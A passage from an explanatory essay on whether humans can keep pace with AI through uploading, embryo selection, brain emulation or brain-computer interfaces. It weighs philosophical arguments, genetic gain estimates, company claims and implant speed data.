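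### Agar's wager

Agar advises people to refuse uploading without waiting for philosophers to agree. He borrows the case against machine consciousness from John Searle, who imagined himself in a room, following an English rule book for answering questions in Chinese. Searle could give fluent answers while understanding no Chinese, and he thinks computers likewise produce answers without understanding them. Agar expects most philosophers of mind to reject the argument, but says they should still give its conclusion perhaps a 20 per cent chance of being true.

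| | An upload is conscious and is you | An upload has no experiences |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep your brain** | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| **Upload and destroy your brain** | You live, with enormous enhancements | You are dead |

A 20 per cent risk of death does not by itself make uploading irrational. If life as an upload is worth *U* and life with a brain is worth *B*, uploading has the higher expected value when 0.8*U* is greater than *B*, which means *U* must be more than 25 per cent greater than *B*. Agar therefore has to show that the gain would be smaller than 25 per cent or that people should be unusually averse to this risk. He expects medicine to offer very long and healthy lives before anyone can upload, which would raise *B*. He also thinks people have few desires that only an enormously enhanced mind could satisfy, which would limit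 *U*, just as a hundred million dollars is not a hundred times as good as one million for most people.

Agar himself sees little chance of a stable settlement between uploads, whose powers would grow faster and faster, and people who had kept their brains. If he is right, those who refuse to upload may not live the long and healthy lives assumed in the left column of the table. That is a reason for everyone to refuse, as he would like, but once enough others have uploaded, it may become a reason for the last holdouts to join them.

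Agar also argues, without relying on claims about consciousness, that much of what people want depends on being roughly as clever as they are now. Radical enhancement might leave parents able to protect their children but no longer interested in doing so, and he suspects that most parents would find this as chilling as being unable to protect them. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues more generally that what is valuable for one species may not be valuable for another. People could then lose by their own standards while gaining enormously by a posthuman's.

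### The case for becoming posthuman

Transhumanists, who want people to use technology to exceed their present limits, think Agar undervalues what people could become. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), Bostrom calls someone posthuman if their healthy lifespan, intellect or emotional capacity far exceeds what any present human could reach without new technology. People already want to be healthy, understand the world and enjoy music and company. He suggests it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the level of these capacities that is best for us. David Pearce goes further in *The Biointelligence Explosion* and claims that mastering the brain's reward circuits could make unpleasant experience physically impossible.

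Growing up is the best analogy for Bostrom's view. A four-year-old cannot imagine most of what adults care about and will lose interest in nearly all her toys, but growing up is still good for her. The analogy is a partial reply to Schneider, since ordinary development also changes people enormously without killing them. It is a weaker reply to Agar, because losing interest in one's children is very different from outgrowing toys.

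Bostrom addresses the question of survival by describing a favourable case in which the changes come gradually, the person freely chooses each one, and they keep their memories, many of their basic desires and their close relationships. These conditions are sensible, but meeting them takes time. Someone who spends ten years getting used to each improvement will not keep up with machines that improve every few months. Hurrying would sacrifice much of the protection the conditions provide. Competition with AI is therefore one of the worst reasons to become posthuman, even if doing so is a good idea.

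Transhumanists could become posthuman without giving up their brains. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* quotes the movement's FAQ, under which a posthuman can be an AI, an upload or a biological human with many small augmentations. Small augmentations avoid most of the dangers that worry Schneider and Agar, but if Chalmers is right about speed, they will not let people keep up with the machines.

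### Whether better minds should replace us

The FAQ's first option, a purely artificial posthuman, does not require any human to survive. This need not be a loss from the neutral or impartial standpoint that Chalmers contrasts with self-interest. Machines might have much better lives than people and be far more numerous, so the world could be better if humanity left it to them.

Several prominent people in technology have found such ideas attractive. Max Tegmark writes in *Life 3.0* (2017) that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, defended digital life as a desirable next step and called Elon Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. The computer scientist Richard Sutton said in a 2023 talk that people should prepare for succession by AI and not fear it. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella describes a "worthy successor" as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that one would gladly let it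 determine the future instead of humanity. In June 2025, *Wired* reported on a symposium he held about the idea at a San Francisco mansion. *Unpicking Extinction* tentatively interprets effective accelerationism, a movement for faster technological progress, as not favouring human minds.

They do not all argue in the same way. Sutton relies heavily on the claim that succession is inevitable, which would not make it good, since everyone's death is inevitable too. Faggella demands more of a successor, including consciousness, and wants governments to coordinate so that nobody builds an unworthy one first. Others are merely undecided. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, a critical essay, describes the investor Peter Thiel hesitating when an interviewer asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. (He eventually said yes.)

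Even on its own terms, the impartial argument supports creating good successors much more than it supports removing people. Suppose machines could get 1,000 times as much welfare as people from the same resources. Reserving 1 per cent of all resources for people would reduce total welfare by about 1 per cent. Someone who cared only about total welfare would reject even that loss, but someone who also thought human survival important in itself could secure it with only a small reduction in welfare.

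Many people would give up far more to prevent human extinction. Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy of brain emulations. According to a reply to Hanson published by Econlib (2016), the destruction of humanity by robots would be the worst thing that ever happened, and infinitely many emulations would not make up for it. Few impartial theorists would accept the second claim, but one can reject it and still think that people have a right not to be killed for the sake of better-off strangers, whether machines or other people.

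Doubt about machine consciousness is a problem for the argument even among those who reject any preference for humans. The blog post *they might turn me into a luddite at this rate* (2023) quotes a distinction between final extinction, in which humanity dies out and leaves no successors, and normative extinction, in which the successors lack something they ought to have. Machines that built a flourishing civilisation but felt nothing would be an example of normative extinction. Weighting outcomes by their probability does not remove the worry. A one-in-ten chance of 1,000 times as much welfare has 100 times the expected value of keeping things as they are, but it leaves a nine-in-ten chance that nobody would be there to enjoy anything.

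Nobody has to take that gamble soon. According to *Unpicking Extinction*, even an impartial theorist can accept Bostrom's reason for avoiding extinction, which is that people do not yet know what they should want for the future and so should put off irreversible choices until they are wiser. If they wait, they could still make room later for machine successors that turn out to be conscious and better than us, but extinction could not be undone if the machines turned out to feel nothing.

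## Raising human intelligence by genes or brain emulation, 2014 to 2026

People who want to keep pace with AI without changing greatly might start by becoming somewhat cleverer. Bostrom weighed this option against others in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary written for a discussion group, lists the five routes to a mind far above the human level that he considered: artificial intelligence, brain emulation, better biological brains, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. Bostrom expected AI or emulation to lead furthest. He thought genetic selection might produce people cleverer than anyone who has yet lived, but their brains would still run at the speed of neurons.

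He also asked which technology people should want first. Cleverer people would probably build advanced AI sooner, but they might be better at making it safe. Bostrom leaned towards thinking enhancement would help on balance. Researchers can make AI more capable by trial and error, whereas controlling a superintelligence may take foresight, because people might not survive their first mistake.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, was less sure. Its *New Paper* (2013) argues that the work of building AI is easier to divide among many people than the work of making it safe, so extra talent might speed up the building more. Suppose advanced AI is ten years away and making it safe would take twelve. If smarter researchers halved the time to AI but cut the time to safety by only a quarter, AI would arrive in five years and safety in nine, widening the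 gap from two years to four.

Whichever side is right, enhancement can affect the outcome only if it produces a large gain before AI overtakes people.

### How embryo selection works

Some diseases come from a single gene, such as sickle cell anaemia, which develops in people with a specific mutation in the HBB gene (Porneso, 2026, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*). Intelligence, by contrast, is affected by thousands of genetic variants, nearly all of them very slightly. Researchers look for these variants by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. They can then calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the relevant variants in one person's DNA and gives more weight to those with a stronger link to the trait.

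Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* describes how a clinic removes a few cells from the outer layer of each embryo five to seven days after fertilisation. A laboratory reads the DNA in those cells and calculates a score for each embryo, and the parents can choose the one with the highest score. The process doesn't alter any DNA, so the parents could have had the same child by chance.

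The expected gain over choosing an embryo at random is

gain = *M*(*n*) × σ × √(*r*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of embryos, and *M*(*n*) is the expected highest value among *n* random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trait's standard deviation is σ, which is 15 points for IQ, and *r*² is the share of the population's variation in the trait that the score explains. The formula halves *r*² because siblings have only half as much genetic variance among them as the whole population, as *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* explains.

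With ten embryos, *M* is 1.54. If the score explains 10 per cent of the variation, the expected gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.05, or about 5 IQ points. Other values give the following gains.

| Variation the score explains | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 10% | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Choosing the best of 1,000 embryos would raise expected intelligence only about twice as much as choosing the best of ten, and a typical IVF cycle yields only about five usable embryos. Improving the genetic scores used to rank embryos would help more, although a score has to explain four times as much of the variation in intelligence to double the gain.

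### Why estimates ran from 3 points to 11

Carl Shulman and Bostrom published the best-known early estimate in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), which calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 11.5 IQ points. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), they assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points among siblings and that parents could pick the best embryo. This is equivalent to having a genetic score that explains half of all variation in IQ, which nobody has yet developed.

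In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani, Zuk and colleagues used an existing score that explained 4.3 per cent of the variance. They simulated embryos by combining the genomes of real people, and found that selection would gain about 3 IQ points from ten embryos and 2.5 from five. These gains are close to what the formula predicts, so nearly all of the difference from Shulman and Bostrom's 2014 estimate comes from the quality of the score. Parents could achieve the gains in that earlier estimate only if geneticists learned most of what there is to learn, whereas the 2019 gains were possible at the time.

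These are averages, and an individual child can differ greatly from them. Karavani and colleagues worked out a favourable case in which genes account for 60 per cent of the variation in IQ, doctors can predict all of that from the score and the parents, and the score alone explains 15 per cent. The best of ten embryos from average parents would then have an expected IQ of about 106, but with a 95 per cent chance of an IQ between 88 and 125 and about a one in four chance of being below average. Karavani and colleagues also studied height in 28 large families with grown children. In most of them, the child with the highest score was not the tallest.

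### What companies now claim

Several American companies sell this kind of selection. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) describes Herasight, which screens embryos for IQ, height and longevity as well as disease. According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, selecting embryos with Herasight's IQ predictor adds six to nine points, and the company has accused a competitor, Nucleus Genomics, of making misleading and unreliable predictions.

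Nucleus announced a new model in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports the company's claim of a 14.3-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Choosing the highest-scoring embryo gains only half that gap, or about 7 points, because parents who skipped the test would get an embryo of average score. The formula also gives about 7 points for a score that explains 19 per cent of the variation, the figure Nucleus reports from its test on about 40,000 siblings.

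That 19 per cent includes a correction for the siblings' short reasoning test, which measures intelligence imprecisely. Nucleus estimated how well its score would have predicted a perfect measurement. Researchers often make such corrections, but the result depends on how imprecise they assume the test to be.

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* gives a lower maximum gain. It relies on a study of siblings in which common genetic variants explained 14 per cent of the variation in IQ. Even if a genetic score captured the effect of those variants perfectly, selecting from ten embryos would add only about 6 points. For comparison, when the same person takes an IQ test twice within a month, the scores differ by 8 points on average. If the tests in that study were only 70 per cent reliable, correcting for this would raise the 14 per cent to 20 and the maximum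 gain to about 7 points.

This does not fully reconcile the two sides. Nucleus says its score captures about 62 per cent of the variation due to common variants, which would mean that common variants explain about 31 per cent of the variation in intelligence. An earlier analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, used a similar figure of 33 per cent and found a limit of 9 points. Estimates from unrelated people tend to be higher than estimates from siblings, partly because they can include the effects of social advantages as well as genes. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* explains that genetically similar people often live in the same places and share social and economic circumstances. Nucleus tested its score on siblings, which removes much of this problem, but its result would be more convincing if outside researchers reproduced it.

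A week before the launch, the US advertising industry's watchdog recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can tell which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal. The watchdog could be right even if the 7-point average is accurate, because the height score usually missed the tallest child despite explaining 24 per cent of the variation, more than Nucleus claims for intelligence. In December 2025, committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that doctors should not yet use polygenic screening on patients. A year later, CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing* described Nucleus as offering intelligence predictions and tests for about 2,000 hereditary diseases.

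### Side effects, and a wait of twenty years

Variants that affect intelligence also affect other traits. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* estimates that choosing the embryo with the highest genetic score for years of education from a group of ten would multiply the risk of bipolar disorder by about 1.4, for example from 1 per cent to 1.4 per cent. Variants linked to higher IQ also tend to be linked to autism and lower conscientiousness. Parents could use scores for these traits too, but each extra requirement makes them less likely to pick the embryo with the highest score for intelligence.

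Timing is a bigger problem for anyone hoping to keep up with AI. A child conceived in early 2027 could start a doctorate in about 2049, 22 years later. In 2004, 22 years before 2026, computers could not reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. Unless governments halted AI development in the meantime, the child would grow up to face machines nobody can now foresee.

There would also be few such children. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If selection raised a group's average by 5 points and left its spread unchanged, about one in 260 of that group would have an IQ above 145. But if parents used selection for only one child in a hundred, the total number of people above 145 would rise by only about 2 per cent. This fits Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

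### Repeated selection and gene editing

Shulman and Bostrom expected much larger changes if researchers learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and start again. They thought each round might take six months or less, so a laboratory could fit ten generations into five years. EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection* states that this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations.

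If every round added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50. The real gain would probably be smaller, because selection uses up the variation it works on. Geneticists also calculate the scores from people alive today, so the scores might be wrong for combinations of variants that nobody has ever had. Farmers have changed animals enormously by selection, but they could see how each generation turned out before breeding from it, while a laboratory selecting embryos for ten generations could not check the results in adults until the last embryos had grown up.

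Shulman and Bostrom noted that the procedure would also make children less closely related to the parents who raised them, because the laboratory would need many donors to avoid inbreeding. No one can carry it out yet. Researchers have bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human eggs are much harder to make. City News Service's *Super babies?* describes an attempt by Conception, a company backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to turn blood cells into eggs.

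Gene editing would let people introduce variants that neither parent has. *How to Make Superbabies* gives the usual argument for it, that the gains from embryo selection soon level off, with about 6 IQ points from ten embryos and only 10.5 from a hundred. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. He had targeted one gene, and neither girl received exactly the change he intended. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

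Raising intelligence would require many more edits, and editors would need to know which variants affect it, which embryo selection does not require. People inherit neighbouring stretches of DNA together, so a variant can predict intelligence because it lies close to one that affects it. A selected embryo carries both variants, but an editor who changed only the wrong one would not raise intelligence. Suppose that changing the right variant adds 0.2 points on average, and that geneticists have narrowed each cause down to three neighbouring candidates. Adding 10 points would take 50 useful edits, and an editor would have to make 150 to be sure of including them. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of doing serious damage, only about 22 per cent of embryos would avoid it.

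More precise tools and better maps of which variants matter would improve these odds, but the children would still need about twenty years to grow up. Editing adults would avoid the wait, but doctors would have to reach billions of neurons, and some of the relevant variants may have most of their effect while the brain is forming.

### Law and access

Laws on embryo selection vary widely. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the national regulator has approved, so they may not select for intelligence. No federal law in the United States forbids it, and Live Science considers the practice dangerously underregulated. Editing faces tighter limits. Most countries with a policy on it prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Since 2015, the US Congress has used a clause in its spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials.

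City News Service puts the price of a full cycle of sequencing, scoring and selecting embryos at $50,000 to $200,000, and most of the customers are rich. *Polygenic risk scores and embryonic screening* points out that the scores work best for people whose ancestry is similar to that of the people in the original studies, most of whom had European ancestors.

A gain of 5 points is too small to create the sinister elite that Vinge feared, and rich parents already give their children larger advantages in other ways. His fear applies better to repeated selection or extensive editing, either of which might produce a small group whose abilities no ordinary child could match.

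### Emulating a brain

Brain emulation would not require waiting for children to grow up, and it would not be limited by the speed of neurons. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Bostrom divided destructive uploading into three engineering steps: scanning, reconstruction and simulation. Technicians could scan a preserved brain by cutting it into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software would then reconstruct the wiring by following every neuron from slice to slice and marking the synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. A computer would use that wiring to simulate the brain, preferably with a simulated body.

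Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) survey technical progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, leaving aside consciousness and personal survival. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting those in overlapping fields.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Simulation so far |
|---|---|---|---|
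| Roundworm | 302 | The whole nervous system, in 1986 | Some movements, but not its full behaviour |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the brain | The whole brain, in 2024 | Some circuits, such as those for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a cubic millimetre, or 1/500 of the brain, in 2025 | The whole cortex, but from average data |
| Human | About 86 billion | About a cubic millimetre, in 2024 | No emulation from a scan |

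Brain emulation has succeeded most with the fly. Philip Shiu, a contributor to the 2025 report, and his colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a simulation. When they activated the simulated neurons that sense sugar, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons respond to the taste and start feeding. They had not measured the strength of each connection, which suggests that much can be learned from the wiring alone. But they gave every neuron the same electrical properties and left out hormones and learning, so their simulation could not replace a fly's brain, though it can reproduce some of its reflexes.

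Researchers in the MICrONS project showed videos to a mouse, recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in its visual cortex, and then mapped the wiring of the same tissue, which contains about 500 million synapses. The fly project lacked this combination of data, which lets researchers check whether a simulation built from the wiring behaves as the living tissue did. In November 2025, the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, and Japanese partners announced a simulation of an entire mouse cortex, with nearly ten million neurons. They built it from typical numbers of cells and connections, so it does not copy any particular mouse's cortex and could not preserve anything a mouse had learned.

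The most obvious obstacle to mapping a human brain is its size. The images of one cubic millimetre of human cortex take up about 1,400 terabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, so its images would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. Software also makes mistakes when it traces neurons, and people spent about 33 years of combined work correcting them for the fly's brain. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would need about 20 million years of work. Better software could reduce that enormously, and mapping a human brain would be impractical without it.

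Size does not seem to be the only obstacle. The roundworm has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years, but nobody has produced a simulation that does everything the worm does. An electron microscope shows where neurons connect, but not directly how strongly they affect one another or how those effects change with experience. Researchers can learn more by recording the living brain, but no existing method can record every neuron in a human brain. An emulation would also need a great deal of computation, possibly much more than Carlsmith's estimates, which are for matching the brain's performance rather than copying each neuron's activity in detail.

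If engineers solved these problems, emulation could give people far more than genes are likely to. An emulation that ran 1,000 times as fast as a brain could do 1,000 years of thinking about how to make AI safe in one calendar year, which is the best reason to want emulation before AI. But Bostrom doubted that people should hurry to develop it. Engineers with a partial understanding of the brain might build brain-like AI before anyone completed an emulation, and he thought such AI could be especially hard to make safe. Even if emulations came first, they would still face the risks of AI when it arrived. AI is much more likely to come first, since AI systems already write research software and nobody has completely emulated even a worm.

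## Brain-computer interfaces and the attempt to match AI speed, 2016 to 2026

A brain-computer interface connects the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or writing signals to it. It leaves the brain in place, so it avoids the main dangers of uploading. Unlike embryo selection, it could also help adults. Elon Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 partly to let people keep up with AI, and Sam Altman later co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs. Musk and Altman give different reasons for merging people with machines.

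### Two arguments for merging

At a summit in Dubai in February 2017, Musk said that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second, while a person typing on a phone manages about ten. He thought people would have to merge with machines to avoid becoming irrelevant, and that the main obstacle was the speed of the connection, especially out of the brain. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*), he predicted that implants would reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years.

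But slow communication does not by itself make someone irrelevant. A president who signs or vetoes a bill conveys only one bit of information, but it matters because the president has authority. A fast connection to someone with nothing to add would be of little use. People can still lose control of a fast machine because they are too slow, as Wiener argued, but typing is only part of the delay. Suppose someone spends five minutes deciding what to ask an AI system, one minute typing the request and ten minutes checking the result. Sending the request instantly would cut the total from sixteen minutes to fifteen.

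In *The Merge* (2017), Altman writes that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be. He concludes that people should want to form one team with the machines, in which all members care about one another. Otherwise, he suspects, people will be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, comparable to the small program that starts a larger one and is then no longer needed.

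Altman's argument works only if the machines seek dominance, which depends on how people design and train them. If they do, connecting them to brains would not necessarily change that. People fight wars even though they belong to one species. A machine wired to someone's brain could still pursue different goals from that person, and other developers could keep building unconnected machines. To prevent conflict, people and machines would need compatible goals, and Altman does not explain how a physical link would produce them.

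Altman's examples make merging less attractive than he intends. He says it has already begun, because phones direct what people do and social media feeds determine how they feel, and he admits he finds the algorithms very hard to resist. If that is merging, it reduces people's influence over their own lives. Altman also counts becoming close friends with a chatbot as a possible form of merging. That form is much weaker than a mind and a machine acting as one system, and its spread is not evidence that the stronger form is coming.

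### How an implant reads an intention

An accident in 2016 left Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, paralysed from the neck down. *The Merge*, a magazine profile by Vance with the same title as Altman's essay, describes Arbaugh's operation in January 2024. A surgeon removed a circular piece of his skull, and a robot sewed fine threads carrying electrodes into his motor cortex, which controls movement. Neurons send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes, and an electrode very close to a neuron can detect them as small changes in voltage. A coin-sized device in Arbaugh's skull sends these signals wirelessly to a computer.

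Software called a decoder then converts the signals into commands. Suppose one neuron fires 20 times a second when Arbaugh rests and 40 times when he tries to move his hand to the right, while another neuron does the same when he tries to move it to the left. The decoder can subtract the second rate from the first and move the cursor to the right in proportion to the result. Real decoders combine signals from many electrodes. During calibration, the user tries to follow a target on the screen, and the decoder learns how much weight to give each electrode. The signals drift over time, so users have to recalibrate.

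Typing works similarly. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which the participants attempted the finger movements they would make on a keyboard. A decoder turned these attempts into letters, and a language model corrected the text. One participant reached 22 words per minute with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong. The language model supplied some of the information in the finished sentences, because it predicts which words are likely to follow one another.

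These systems detect attempted movements, including those of the muscles used in speech. They do not extract plans or arguments the user has not yet put into words.

### What users can do

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, but many failed in the early patients. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that 80 to 85 per cent malfunctioned in Arbaugh's brain and that only about 400 were providing signals in the second patient's. According to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), the company says it later changed its methods and got better signals in 18 of the next 20 participants, with no serious harm from the device.

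Neuralink measures cursor control with a game in which the user selects highlighted squares on a grid. The rate is

bits per second = log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1) × (*correct* − *wrong*) / *t*

where *N* is the number of squares, *correct* and *wrong* count the user's selections, and *t* is the time in seconds. On a grid of 35 by 35 squares, each correct selection is worth about 10.3 bits. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* reports that Arbaugh reached 9.51 bits per second in 2024 with only 15 per cent of his electrodes active. The number of electrodes was evidently not the main limit on his speed.

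In October 2026 Neuralink announced a record of 11.32 bits per second, or about 11 correct selections every ten seconds on such a grid. The company says that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse and that the record exceeds what most of them can do, but nobody has checked the comparison independently, according to the news outlet ETV Bharat (2026). Neuralink also trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain activity, which cut calibration for some of them from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week.

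Human Progress quotes a Reuters report that Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. By November it had more than 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the late-stage study a company normally needs before seeking approval to sell a device. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant is still experimental.

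| Developer | How it reads the brain | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink | Electrode threads in the motor cortex | More than 30 participants; 11.32 bits per second with a cursor; up to 40 words per minute |
| BrainGate (the Brown University trial) | Electrodes in the motor cortex | Two participants in the typing study; up to 22 words per minute |
| University of California, Davis | Electrodes in the region that controls speech | One man with 99 per cent accurate speech over two years |
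| Synchron | A device inside a blood vessel near the motor cortex | People with paralysis control computers without open brain surgery |
| Merge Labs | Ultrasound and molecules (planned) | No announced results in people |

Brain-computer interfaces have changed some people's lives. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, describes a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, who works full time and uses his implant without researchers present. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* describes a man who plays a fast video game by imagining finger taps and hand movements. He previously tapped on a tablet with a stick held in his mouth.

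CHIP's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that a participant used his implant to phone his wife in a synthetic voice and to give instructions to Grok, an AI system from another of Musk's companies. This looks more like merging with AI, but the participant was still giving commands, as someone else might with a keyboard, while Grok did the work separately. Neuralink tested this prototype with one person and has not published figures for its speed or accuracy.

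### Merge Labs and interfaces without brain surgery

Few healthy people are likely to accept brain surgery to move a cursor slightly faster. Merge Labs, which announced 252 million dollars in seed funding in January 2026, wants to avoid surgery. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI took part in the funding and that Altman co-founded the company in a personal capacity. The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* notes that the size of OpenAI's contribution is unknown.

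Merge plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes and to exchange signals with them by ultrasound, which can travel deep into the body. Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026) reports that Merge would infer neural activity from changes in blood flow. Active neurons draw more blood, but blood flow takes about a second or longer to respond, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second. Blood flow can therefore show that a region is active, but not exactly which neurons fired or when.

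Engineered molecules might provide a more direct signal than blood flow. Mikhail Shapiro, one of Merge's founders, has engineered cells to make gas-filled proteins that scatter ultrasound. If neurons made a protein whose echo changed whenever they fired, a scanner could detect their activity without waiting for blood flow to change. But doctors would first have to deliver the genes for this protein safely to many neurons, so an interface without electrodes could still be a serious medical intervention.

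Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026) quotes Merge as thinking of the effort "in decades rather than years". That timescale may be realistic, but it fits badly with the goal of keeping up with AI. Smaller companies are trying similar things. Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million for ultrasound interfaces (Constantin, 2026, *‘The pieces are finally in place’*). Kurzweil, who predicted that nanorobots would connect to our brains in the 2030s, now advises Subsense, which hopes people will inhale its nanoparticles through the nose (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*).

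### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond the normal range or gives them an ability that people normally lack. They call it a "therapeutic enhancement" if it also treats an illness. Technology that lets a paralysed person move a cursor by thought is an example, because the method is unusual even though using a computer is an ordinary ability.

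Brain implants help people keep pace with AI only if they improve what users can do. The record for cursor control by implant is at most about 40 per cent above the average for a mouse, on one narrow task. Typing by implant is still slower than ordinary typing, and the device does not make its user better at deciding what to type. An implant greatly benefits someone who has no other way to use a computer, but a healthy person would risk bleeding, infection or brain damage for very little gain.

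Implants might still become much faster than the hand or voice at sending information if engineers keep improving them. Whether this would help depends on how fast the brain can produce something to send.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimated that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second. At five letters to a word, a typist who writes 120 words per minute presses about ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter adds only about one bit, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. On the same assumptions, the implants compare as follows.

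| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| BrainGate's typing implant | 22 | 1.8 |
| Neuralink's typing implant | 40 | 3.3 |
| Fast typing by hand | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for its speech implant | 140 | 12 |
| Ordinary speech | 160 | 13 |

Reaching the goal of 140 words per minute, which Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) describes as conversational speed, would restore users to roughly the speed at which healthy people already speak.

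Zheng and Meister found similar rates in tasks that do not depend on fingers or tongues, which suggests that these do not cause the limit. People who solve a Rubik's Cube blindfolded have to memorise its position first. There are about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible positions, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. A champion memorised the position in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising packs of cards managed about 18 bits per second.

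The senses take in around a billion bits per second, but the brain uses only a tiny part of this to choose what to do. Zheng and Meister suggest that the brain handles one thing at a time when making these choices, as a chess player considers one line of play and then another. They predict that even through an implant, Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve him just as well.

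A person can send a message only as fast as they can produce it or the connection can carry it, whichever is slower. The connection limits someone who can only pick out letters at 1 bit per second, so a better one could make them ten times as fast. But a million-bit connection would probably change little for someone who already speaks at 13 bits per second.

A test by Paradromics, another implant company, shows that an implant can carry much more than 10 bits per second. Paradromics' *Clinical Study* claims more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds. The company obtained that rate by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. The sheep did not have to decide anything, so the rate does not measure how fast they could think. The result makes it more likely that thought, rather than the implant, would be the limit.

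### Replies from defenders

Sauerbrei and Pruszynski (2025), in *The Brain Works at More Than 10 Bits per Second*, object that the estimate leaves out the rapid, unconscious processing that controls the body. Someone walking over rocks adjusts dozens of muscles without deliberately choosing how. The objection matters for robotic limbs, which could use such signals. It helps Musk less, because people wanted to keep up with AI in reasoning and decisions, which seem to be the slow part.

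A more ambitious reply is that an interface could pick up ideas before a person turns them into words. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, a 2024 essay in favour of merging with AI, imagines someone with many half-formed connections in mind for an essay. An AI system would read them all, turn them into a request and produce the essay in seconds. It might also learn things people cannot easily write down, such as a craftsman's feel for a material.

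If this worked, people could skip the slow step of composing a message, but no present implant comes close. A half-formed idea may also lack definite content for a machine to read. The person might not have decided whether the essay should support a new tax, for example, and would normally find out by writing it. If the AI settles the question, it has supplied part of the judgment. The person can read the essay and reject it, but that takes time and makes them a reviewer again.

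Hyperdimensional also compares AI to writing, which let people follow chains of reasoning too long to hold in memory. The comparison is good evidence that a tool can improve thinking without speeding up the brain. It does not particularly favour implants, since writing needed no connection to the brain. The essay concentrates on headphones, headsets and other non-invasive devices, and accepts that a better user interface may be enough. It concedes that nobody knows whether any of this will let people keep pace.

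### The horse and the Model T

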